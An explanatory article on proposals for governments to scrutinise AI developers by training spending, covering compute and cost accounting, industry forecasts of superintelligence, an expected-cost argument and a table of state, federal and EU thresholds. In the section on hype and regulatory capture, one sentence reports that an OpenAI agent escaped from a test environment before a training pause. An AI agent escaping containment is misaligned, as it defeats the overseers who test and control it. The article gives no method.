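# Government oversight of AI training spending before superintelligence: the case and its critics

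## What training spending is and how it is measured

Government oversight of AI training spending is a proposal for the state to monitor the developers that spend most on building AI, starting before any of them has built something that could do great harm. Supporters point out that the leading companies say superintelligence may be only years away and spend enormous sums to build it. They argue that a government that waits for the finished system will act too late. Critics answer that spending is a poor guide to danger, since a cheap model can do harm and an expensive one can be harmless.

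Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that no human can beat falls well short of this because it does only one kind of work. "Training spending" is a looser term that covers three measures. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into one model. Training cost is the amount of money spent on those operations. Research spending is what a developer spends in a year on building AI, including experiments, failed runs and staff. For the same company in the same year, research spending can be ten or more times the training cost of its released models, so a good deal of the dispute depends on which figure a speaker means.

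### What happens in a training run

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts their values. To train a language model, a computer has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and shifts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this for trillions of tokens, on thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months. The whole process, from the first adjustment to the last, is called a training run.

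Developers call this first stage pre-training. It produces a model that continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. In the next stage, post-training, people or other models supply examples of good answers, and the model learns to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Since 2024, post-training has also included reasoning training, in which the model attempts problems at length and receives a reward when it solves them.

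Reasoning training can improve a model greatly with little computation. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, and writers from Google DeepMind compared two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model o1, which Epoch took to be the same model with further training, scored 77%, and the further training had probably used less than a tenth of the original computation. The link between the models and the figure of a tenth are Epoch's best guesses, because OpenAI has published neither, and part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered. Even so, according to the essay, the older practice of counting only pre-training has become risky. Pre-training made up 90 to 99% of a model's training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act, but by 2025 the computation for reasoning training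 was growing tenfold every three to five months.

### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers inside a computer. Totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and reaching 10^26 in the same time would take about half a million chips.

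For pre-training there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chip performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, because the chip multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

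Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so for them the formula should count only the parameters each token uses. The formula works poorly for reasoning training because the model must also generate all its attempts, which uses computation before any learning takes place. But for pre-training the estimate is accurate enough for planning, and a developer sets the parameter count and the number of training tokens before the run starts. An outsider who knows both numbers can make the same estimate.

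### From operations to dollars

Converting operations into dollars also requires assumptions about a chip's speed and rental price. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it does 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, that run costs about $140 million. Under the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and the 400-billion-parameter model above costs about $50 million. With 100,000 chips, the 10^26 run would take about a month.

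Most of the uncertainty is in how much useful computation a chip does, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The figure of 4 × 10^14 is about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula with less generous inputs: 15 to 35% of top speed for pre-training, a lower share for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those inputs, 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million in 2024, using a rental price of $1.80 that they called rather optimistic. Estimates for the same amount of computation can therefore differ by a factor of eight without any of them containing an error.

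Prices also fall. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate the $140 million run costs $70 million after 2.1 years and $35 million after 4.2. A threshold, meaning a number above which a model or a developer comes under a legal duty, will drift accordingly. If a law fixes its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, it reaches cheaper and cheaper projects as time passes. If it fixes the threshold at $100 million, that sum buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the assumptions above and twice as much 2.1 years later, so the law lets ever larger runs go by. (The computation needed for a given level of ability falls as well, for different reasons.)

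### The final run and the research budget

The dollar figures so far cover one successful run. To get there, a developer also pays for small runs to test ideas, medium ones to see whether the ideas still work at scale, and models that disappoint and are never released. Denain and Wu estimated how much of the spending on computing for research and development goes to the final runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong.

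Three companies are a small sample, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without one family of video models whose training cost is very uncertain. The percentages also measure spending, and the final run's share of computing operations is probably higher, because research chips are idle more often than chips on a final run. Even so, companies of very different sizes in two countries all spent most of their research computing budgets on something other than the models they released.

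AI companies pay for salaries as well as computing. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were $9.7 billion. About $4.1 billion went to computing for research, $2.7 billion to computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else.

Spending on the final run and on research have both grown, though no longer at the same rate. In March 2024 *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the cost of a frontier model's final run in the tens of millions of dollars and the full cost, including experiments, at around $100 million. The cost of the largest runs was then doubling about every ten months. On that trend, a $50 million run would have become a $500 million run by December 2026, and some runs may well have cost that much. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI had raised training compute about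 a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern. And Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, as China's 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is under $140 million each on the assumptions above. The company's largest models may have used more, as a reply to backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong.

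Company spending shows no such pause. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Research and development therefore took at least $4.5 billion in six months, and a single run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 3% of that. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third-quarter figure at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. He estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI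 has committed to roughly $50 billion of computing in 2026.

These totals mix training with inference compute, the computation a finished model uses while answering or acting, so they overstate what goes into building models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, but this is future spending, and some of the contracts run for twenty years. Growth by a factor of three or four a year cannot last indefinitely. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped developers together used probably under half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Once they use most of it, their use can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

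### What goes into the count

Whether a model exceeds a threshold set by law depends on what its developer may leave out of the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting all technical spending on the project, including spending on versions that were trained and then discarded. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large developers, recommended leaving discarded versions out. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because later training was usually around 1% of the total when they wrote. That reason is weaker now, but their practical reason has held up better. Developers and their customers adjust finished models repeatedly, and a new count each time would create too much paperwork.

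Distillation, which is training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes the largest gap between a model's reported cost and the full cost of producing it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that V3 had learned from another DeepSeek model, R1, and that the figure left out R1's cost. Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 essay that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took computation equal to about a quarter of that model's pre-training budget, and called this an extreme case.

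The table applies these choices to an imaginary project to train the 400-billion-parameter model. Its post-training is a fifth of its pre-training, the proportion Epoch AI gives for an early DeepSeek reasoning model, and its synthetic data is modeled on phi-4's.

| What the developer counts (each row adds to the one above) | Total FLOP | Cost at $2 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the released model | 3.6 × 10^25 | $50 million |
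| Post-training | 4.3 × 10^25 | $60 million |
| Synthetic data | 5.2 × 10^25 | $73 million |
| One abandoned full-size attempt | 8.8 × 10^25 | $123 million |
| A teacher model of 10^26 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^26 | $261 million |

One project thus lands on either side of 10^26 FLOP, and on either side of $100 million, depending on the rule book.

There are good reasons to exclude some costs. Casper and colleagues would let a developer leave out the cost of an open model it downloads for free, since it often can't find out what the model cost and anyone else could download it too. But a developer would still have to count its own model if it openly released it half-finished and then built on it within, say, six months. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that companies can't avoid a legal duty by testing less. This exemption might not change the total much, since Anthropic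 estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Spending also doesn't always track the number of operations. Text from human experts is expensive and uses no computation, while text from a model is cheap and uses a lot. A developer facing a threshold on only one of these measures can stay under it by shifting its project towards the other, so Casper and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each. Some research also contributes to more than one model. An experiment in January may shape three models released in the autumn, and any division of its cost among them is arbitrary. Counting a company's research spending for the whole year avoids this problem but doesn't show how much was spent on any single model. Existing laws differ in which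 of these measures they use.

### Scrutiny, permission and limits

Where to set a threshold is a separate question from what should happen above it. A scrutiny rule requires a developer above the threshold to tell the government what it is doing, test its models for dangerous abilities, or let an auditor in, but allows it to continue in the meantime. A permission rule makes the developer wait for approval, as a drug maker waits for a medicines regulator. A limit forbids going past a certain point, whatever the tests show. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines scrutiny and limits in a single sentence, describing thresholds above which training "must be reported, monitored, and potentially banned", and people often combine the two in the same way in public debate.

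Proposals from the companies show the difference between scrutiny and a limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, offers voluntary scrutiny through access for outside evaluators and regular figures on how the company divides its computing. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the leading developers coordinate around pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, to slow the growth of abilities. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, describes this as a shared training limit and reports Anthropic's reply that such a limit would miss the gains from reinforcement learning.

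Mistakenly covering a harmless developer does more harm as the rules get stricter. A developer that only comes under scrutiny has to write some reports and run some tests. Under a permission rule it may lose months, and under a limit it loses the model. Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light and provisional duties. They compare a compute threshold to the US Environmental Protection Agency's screening for pollution, in which a concentration above a set level leads to a fuller study, and the results determine what happens next. They would let a few precautions, such as strong security against theft of the model, start at the threshold itself, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they were unnecessary. Evidence that spending roughly tracks danger might justify a reporting duty but still be far too weak to justify a ban. However, if the office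 that receives the test results can also order a halt, a developer that has filed its report is in effect waiting for permission.

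## The argument from developers' own forecasts

The case for scrutinising big spenders before any of them has built superintelligence has five premises:

1. The leading developers predict superintelligence within a few years.
2. Their word, and the money they put behind it, is some evidence that they are right.
3. Even a modest chance of superintelligence justifies scrutiny.
4. Spending identifies the companies that might build it.
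5. Governments can do something useful before it exists.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Later sections examine premises 4 and 5. The first three depend on what the developers have said, how far to believe them, and how confident a government needs to be before it acts.

### What the heads of the companies have said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has moved his forecast for superintelligence earlier. In September 2024 he wrote that it was "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" (Morris, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, 2024). Two to three thousand days from then would run from March 2030 to December 2032. In 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", without giving a date. At a summit in India in February 2026 he said that early versions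 of "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centres than outside them, Outlook Business reported. He acknowledged that he might be wrong (Deepali, *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*, 2026). On a podcast released on 6 December 2026 he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, but that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029 (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026).

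Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". After a summit in Paris in early 2025, Anthropic said it expected such AI "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In January 2026, Semafor reported, Amodei wrote that it could be two years away and that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve with more computing power, held for "a year or two longer". In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

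Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more cautious. He said at the India summit that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, was five to eight years away, or between 2031 and 2034. He said existing systems still lacked consistency and the ability to plan far ahead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" but gave no date. Elon Musk of xAI told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest.

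These forecasts are about different things. An "early version" of superintelligence falls short of full superintelligence, and general intelligence falls further short. Premise 1 is true of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose leaders have all named dates before 2030 for something at or near superintelligence. It is only loosely true of Google DeepMind and Meta.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than a thousand people who work at these companies signed a more careful statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI, in case slowing it becomes necessary. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The statement had 1,134 signers when The Next Web first reported on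 it, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it five days after publication. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

The signers wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They saw a real risk that AI's abilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They gave no date, said the size of the speed-up was hard to predict, and did not mention superintelligence or spending. The letter supports premise 1 only indirectly, because automated research is one route to superintelligence.

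The letter adds the views of a wider range of people. Many of the signers build or test the models themselves and don't have a company to pitch to investors, although many probably own shares in one. Some added comments. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer with three years' experience of testing what models can do, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Zhao wrote that the leading companies had almost reached AI that could beat the best humans by nearly any measure of intelligence, which is more specific than anything Zuckerberg had said. The share of employees who agree can't be worked out from the number of signatures, because nobody counted the people who read the letter and declined to sign.

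### Dates from outside the companies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has forecast a date for automated research. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The group's main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

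In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A month later, Kokotajlo's median date for the superhuman researcher was May 2027, and his co-authors' medians were later in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

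The main reason for the November forecast was an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It combined the results of many tests into one score and found that the score of Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15, as 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI's help with research. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

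The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and when it changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, it got values from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't account for the speed-up, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

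Some people who take the METR findings seriously don't accept the group's dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Sanders notes that many researchers doubt that a rapid takeoff is close, because computing power and energy are limited and the real world is complicated.

### How much the forecasts are worth

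Premise 2 requires only that the forecasts be some evidence. Developers know things that outsiders don't, because they see their models months before release, know which experiments failed, and can watch how much of their own research AI is doing. Mowshowitz complained that people who changed their minds after the METR report should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He is right that the report mostly agreed with the companies, but METR, unlike them, wasn't trying to raise money.

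Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described AI as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". The essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, as Lotz noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Two days later, Altman promised that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Both men may have been sincere, but they had good reasons to talk like this whether or not superintelligence was near, so their statements are weaker evidence that it was.

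Executives' announcements that superintelligence is near are weak evidence, because executives can gain from making them even when they are false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of announcing that superintelligence is near if it is, and a 60% chance if it is not. A listener who had put the probability that it is near at 10% should raise it to about 14% on hearing the announcement. If the executive had little to gain from a false announcement, and the chance of making one were only 10%, the same listener should raise it to 50%.

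Buying chips commits developers to more than making a forecast does, but the spending is not independent evidence that their forecasts are right. Much of the money belongs to investors, who may have provided it partly because of those forecasts. A company that expected only better products and more customers might also spend just as heavily. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion that *AI 2027* had predicted.

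The outside forecasts also depend on the companies. The AI Futures Project changed its dates mainly because of METR, which used Anthropic's internal data. Treating Anthropic, METR and the AI Futures Project as three separate sources therefore counts some of the same evidence three times. The AI Futures Project also campaigns. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposed ways for the US government to slow AI down, and near dates make that case more urgent. However, the group doesn't sell AI models, and it publishes its mistakes.

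### The record so far

The clearest miss is Musk's March 2024 prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. When that had not happened by the end of 2025, he moved the date to 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's forecast range of 2026 to 2030 has not yet passed, but its earliest year is nearly over, and in late 2026 Amodei was still writing about powerful AI as something to prepare for.

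Altman has done better on nearer and smaller predictions. In *The Gentle Singularity* he expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". In July 2026 Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote, in a comment on the employees' letter, that AI was making breakthroughs at the frontier of mathematics. Altman's next prediction, for 2027, was robots that do real-world tasks. A correct forecast about mathematics lends only a little support to a forecast about superintelligence, since a model can prove theorems and still be poor at most other intellectual work.

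The AI Futures Project has the best-documented forecasting record, and its errors have gone in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a standard programming test would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%.

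In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. Kokotajlo then gave even odds to a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. By December, he had moved that median about nineteen months earlier, to May 2027.

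A forecast date that can move nineteen months in less than four months is not precise enough to plan around. But the record doesn't justify adding a few years to every forecast, because the most recent large error was a forecast that was too cautious. The forecasts support a weak form of Premise 2. They make superintelligence within a few years too likely to dismiss, but they don't make it probable on their own.

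### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the companies gain from their own warnings. When Amodei called for binding rules in June 2026, Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected him to be accused of two things. The first was using frightening scenarios as marketing, since a product that might threaten the world must be powerful. The second was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, here to lock in Anthropic's lead. In December, Terry wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

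The usual reply is that companies don't normally put themselves at a competitive disadvantage to make a false claim look sincere. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) covers a post in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

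These costs are some evidence of sincerity, but both estimates come from the companies that bore them. OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to stop, because one of its agents had just escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, since Amodei said no security incident had prompted it.

A company gives up less by asking for rules that bind everybody than by acting alone. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. A company risks almost nothing by supporting a rule that vague. An executive who gives up six weeks of his lead probably does believe what he says, but he can still be wrong about 2028.

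Whether regulatory capture is a danger depends on which companies have to comply. Suppose the required paperwork costs each company $10 million a year. That is about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but 7% of the research computing budget of MiniMax, a small Chinese developer. Rules that applied to both would therefore help Anthropic, unlike rules that covered only the largest spenders. Lawfare observed that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies. If the exemption relied on a fixed compute threshold, however, fewer small companies would remain exempt as computing gets cheaper.

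So the hype charge weakens premise 2, and the capture charge is mainly a warning about how to draft the rule. Someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates to make money should want outsiders to check its figures, and neither charge gives a government much reason not to examine the largest developers.

### Two versions of the argument

In its strong form, the argument is that the forecasts are probably right and governments must therefore prepare for superintelligence by about 2030. This form of the argument is no more reliable than the forecasts.

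The conditional version of the argument is more modest. If a company tells the public that it may soon build something people could lose control of, and spends billions of dollars trying, it owes the public an account of what it is doing, whether or not it succeeds. Altman said in December 2026 that he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. If he is right about how close it is, officials need to know early. If he is wrong, investors, customers and legislators have been making decisions on bad information, and an honest account would help them find out. If METR had found only ordinary progress when it visited Anthropic, that would have been just as useful to know.

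One objection is that entrepreneurs often make grand promises, and governments don't inspect every start-up that claims it will cure cancer. But a failed cancer drug mostly hurts its investors, and a company needs a regulator's approval before giving it to patients. The harm AI developers describe would fall on people who never agreed to take part, and developers can train a model without asking anyone's permission.

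A better objection is that the conditional version punishes candour. If a chief executive's forecasts bring his company under scrutiny, he can stop making them. Hassabis, who gives later dates, would face less scrutiny than Altman even if Google DeepMind were as far along as OpenAI. Basing the duty on spending avoids this, since a company can stop making forecasts much more easily than it can stop buying chips. The public would still be entitled to an account because of the forecasts, but a company's spending would determine whether it had to give one. This works only if premise 4 is true.

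Supporters of the conditional version also sometimes want more than it justifies. It justifies scrutiny, but not a permission rule or a limit, which would do serious damage if the forecasts were wrong. Amodei's position has been consistent with this. In 2025 he backed only disclosure rules, arguing that laws written before the risks were clear could easily miss them. In June 2026, once he thought the risks had arrived, he asked for a government power to block dangerous models.

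### How small a chance is enough

Premise 3 can be tested with an expected-cost calculation, in which each possible loss is multiplied by its probability. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that scrutinising the largest developers for five years costs governments and companies $1 billion in total. The expected benefit is the product of four numbers:

- the chance that superintelligence arrives in those five years (10%)
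- the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, if nobody has scrutinised the developers (5%)
- the loss in such a catastrophe ($20 trillion)
- the share of that risk that scrutiny removes (2%)

The first three inputs give an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.05 × $20 trillion = $100 billion. Scrutiny removes 2% of that loss, or $2 billion, which is twice what the scrutiny costs. In the table, one input changes at a time and the rest keep their starting values.

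| Input | Low value | Benefit | High value | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that superintelligence arrives | 2% | $0.4 billion | 50% | $10 billion |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 1% | $0.4 billion | 20% | $8 billion |
| Size of the loss | $5 trillion | $0.5 billion | $100 trillion | $10 billion |
| Share of the risk that scrutiny removes | −2% | −$2 billion | 10% | $10 billion |

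Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the benefit, but only the last input, the share of the risk that scrutiny removes, can turn the benefit into a loss. It would be negative if, for example, reporting duties slowed down careful developers while careless ones carried on abroad. If it is zero, scrutiny isn't worth paying for, however confident the forecast of superintelligence. With the other inputs at their starting values, scrutiny breaks even when it removes 1% of the risk. The result therefore depends most on the input from premise 5, and less on the dates that people argue about most. Even if the estimated chance of superintelligence were lowered from 50% to 10%, scrutiny would still be worth its cost.

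The dates matter much more for stricter rules. Suppose a halt to training would cost $500 billion in lost output. Since the expected loss is $100 billion, the halt would cost more than it saves even if it removed all of the risk. At a 50% chance of superintelligence, the expected loss is $500 billion, and a perfectly effective halt would just break even. Someone who wants a halt therefore needs either the strong version of the argument or a much larger estimate of the loss.

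An obvious objection to this reasoning is that it can justify anything. If the catastrophe is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it will outweigh any drawback. Some writers treat extinction as an infinite loss, in which case the probability hardly matters. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, accept the logic but doubt that it helps anyone choose a policy. AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the potential losses are enormous with or without restrictions. And if democracies restrict their own developers, research will almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, so the restriction might not reduce the danger.

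The reply is to use finite numbers and check whether the conclusion still holds under a sceptic's estimates. In the example, scrutiny stops being worthwhile when the chance of superintelligence within five years falls below 5%. That threshold is modest but not tiny, and someone who believes the chance is 1% should reject premise 3 on these numbers. But an estimate as low as 1% is hard to justify by the developers' incentives alone, because those incentives are a reason to discount their forecasts, not evidence that superintelligence is far away.

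Winter and Bullock want governments to build the capacity to regulate AI while avoiding rules that slow innovation, and they would spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money on it. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect would repay it a thousand times over in expectation. For that to be true, the effect would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost. A $1 billion programme would need a 5% chance of saving $20 trillion, which in the example means preventing an entire catastrophe that was otherwise certain. With the example's starting values, the same programme is worth $2 billion.

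## What existing laws and bills count: cost, computation, research budget or revenue

Premise 4 is that spending identifies the companies that might build superintelligence. A law based on it has to specify what to count. The EU and the three American states with a frontier AI law count the computation used to train a single model, and the three states then use the developer's revenue to decide how heavy its duties are. None of them counts a developer's whole research budget, although that looks like the obvious choice.

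### Four triggers

A trigger is the quantity that a rule compares with its threshold. Lawmakers and companies have proposed four.

A cost trigger applies when the computation for one model costs more than a set sum. It covers projects that only a few companies can afford, but misses cheap models trained on the outputs of expensive ones. As chips get cheaper, it also misses larger and larger training runs.

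A compute trigger counts operations, so a run of 10^26 FLOP counts the same regardless of who owns the chips or what they paid for them. The trigger misses a company that achieves the same capability with fewer operations, and one that spreads a huge budget over many medium-sized models.

A research-spending trigger counts everything a company spends on AI research in a year, including failed runs and experiments. Of the four triggers, it comes closest to the idea that anyone who spends enough to build superintelligence should have to answer questions. It misses a small team with one cheap but dangerous model. It is also hard to check, because a large company has a lot of freedom to decide which of its engineers and chips are doing "AI research".

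Revenue is the easiest measure to check, since it appears in a company's accounts, and it shows which companies can afford a compliance department. It has little to do with AI, though, because a supermarket chain has far more revenue than a laboratory that is funded by investors and plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence.

Most rules combine two triggers. If a developer must meet both, each one exempts somebody the other would catch.

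### Thresholds, status and duties

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who comes under it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (2023) | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP for one model | Report runs, security and test results to the government |
| EU AI Act (2024) | In force | 10^25 FLOP for one model, or a decision by the EU's AI Office | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, keep it secure |
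| California SB 1047 (2024) | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million for one model | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training; yearly audit; no release at unreasonable risk |
| New York RAISE Act, first version (2025) | Amendments replaced it before it took effect | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million for one model; $5 million for some distilled models | Safety plan before release; incident reports in 72 hours; no release at unreasonable risk |
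| California SB 53 (2025) | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Model descriptions and incident reports; for large companies, a public risk framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus registration and fees for large companies |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later | Two tiers on California's pattern | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit for large companies |
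| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill, not close to passing | $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model | Safety plan and outside audit |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Discussion draft in Congress | A frontier model and $50 million revenue; heavier duties above $500 million | Reports; for large companies, a public framework and two audits a year |
| Anthropic's framework (2026) | Company proposal | 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Risk tests, reports every six months, outside evaluation |

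The 10^26 FLOP figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report but not to get approval. It is still the reference point for most of the state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

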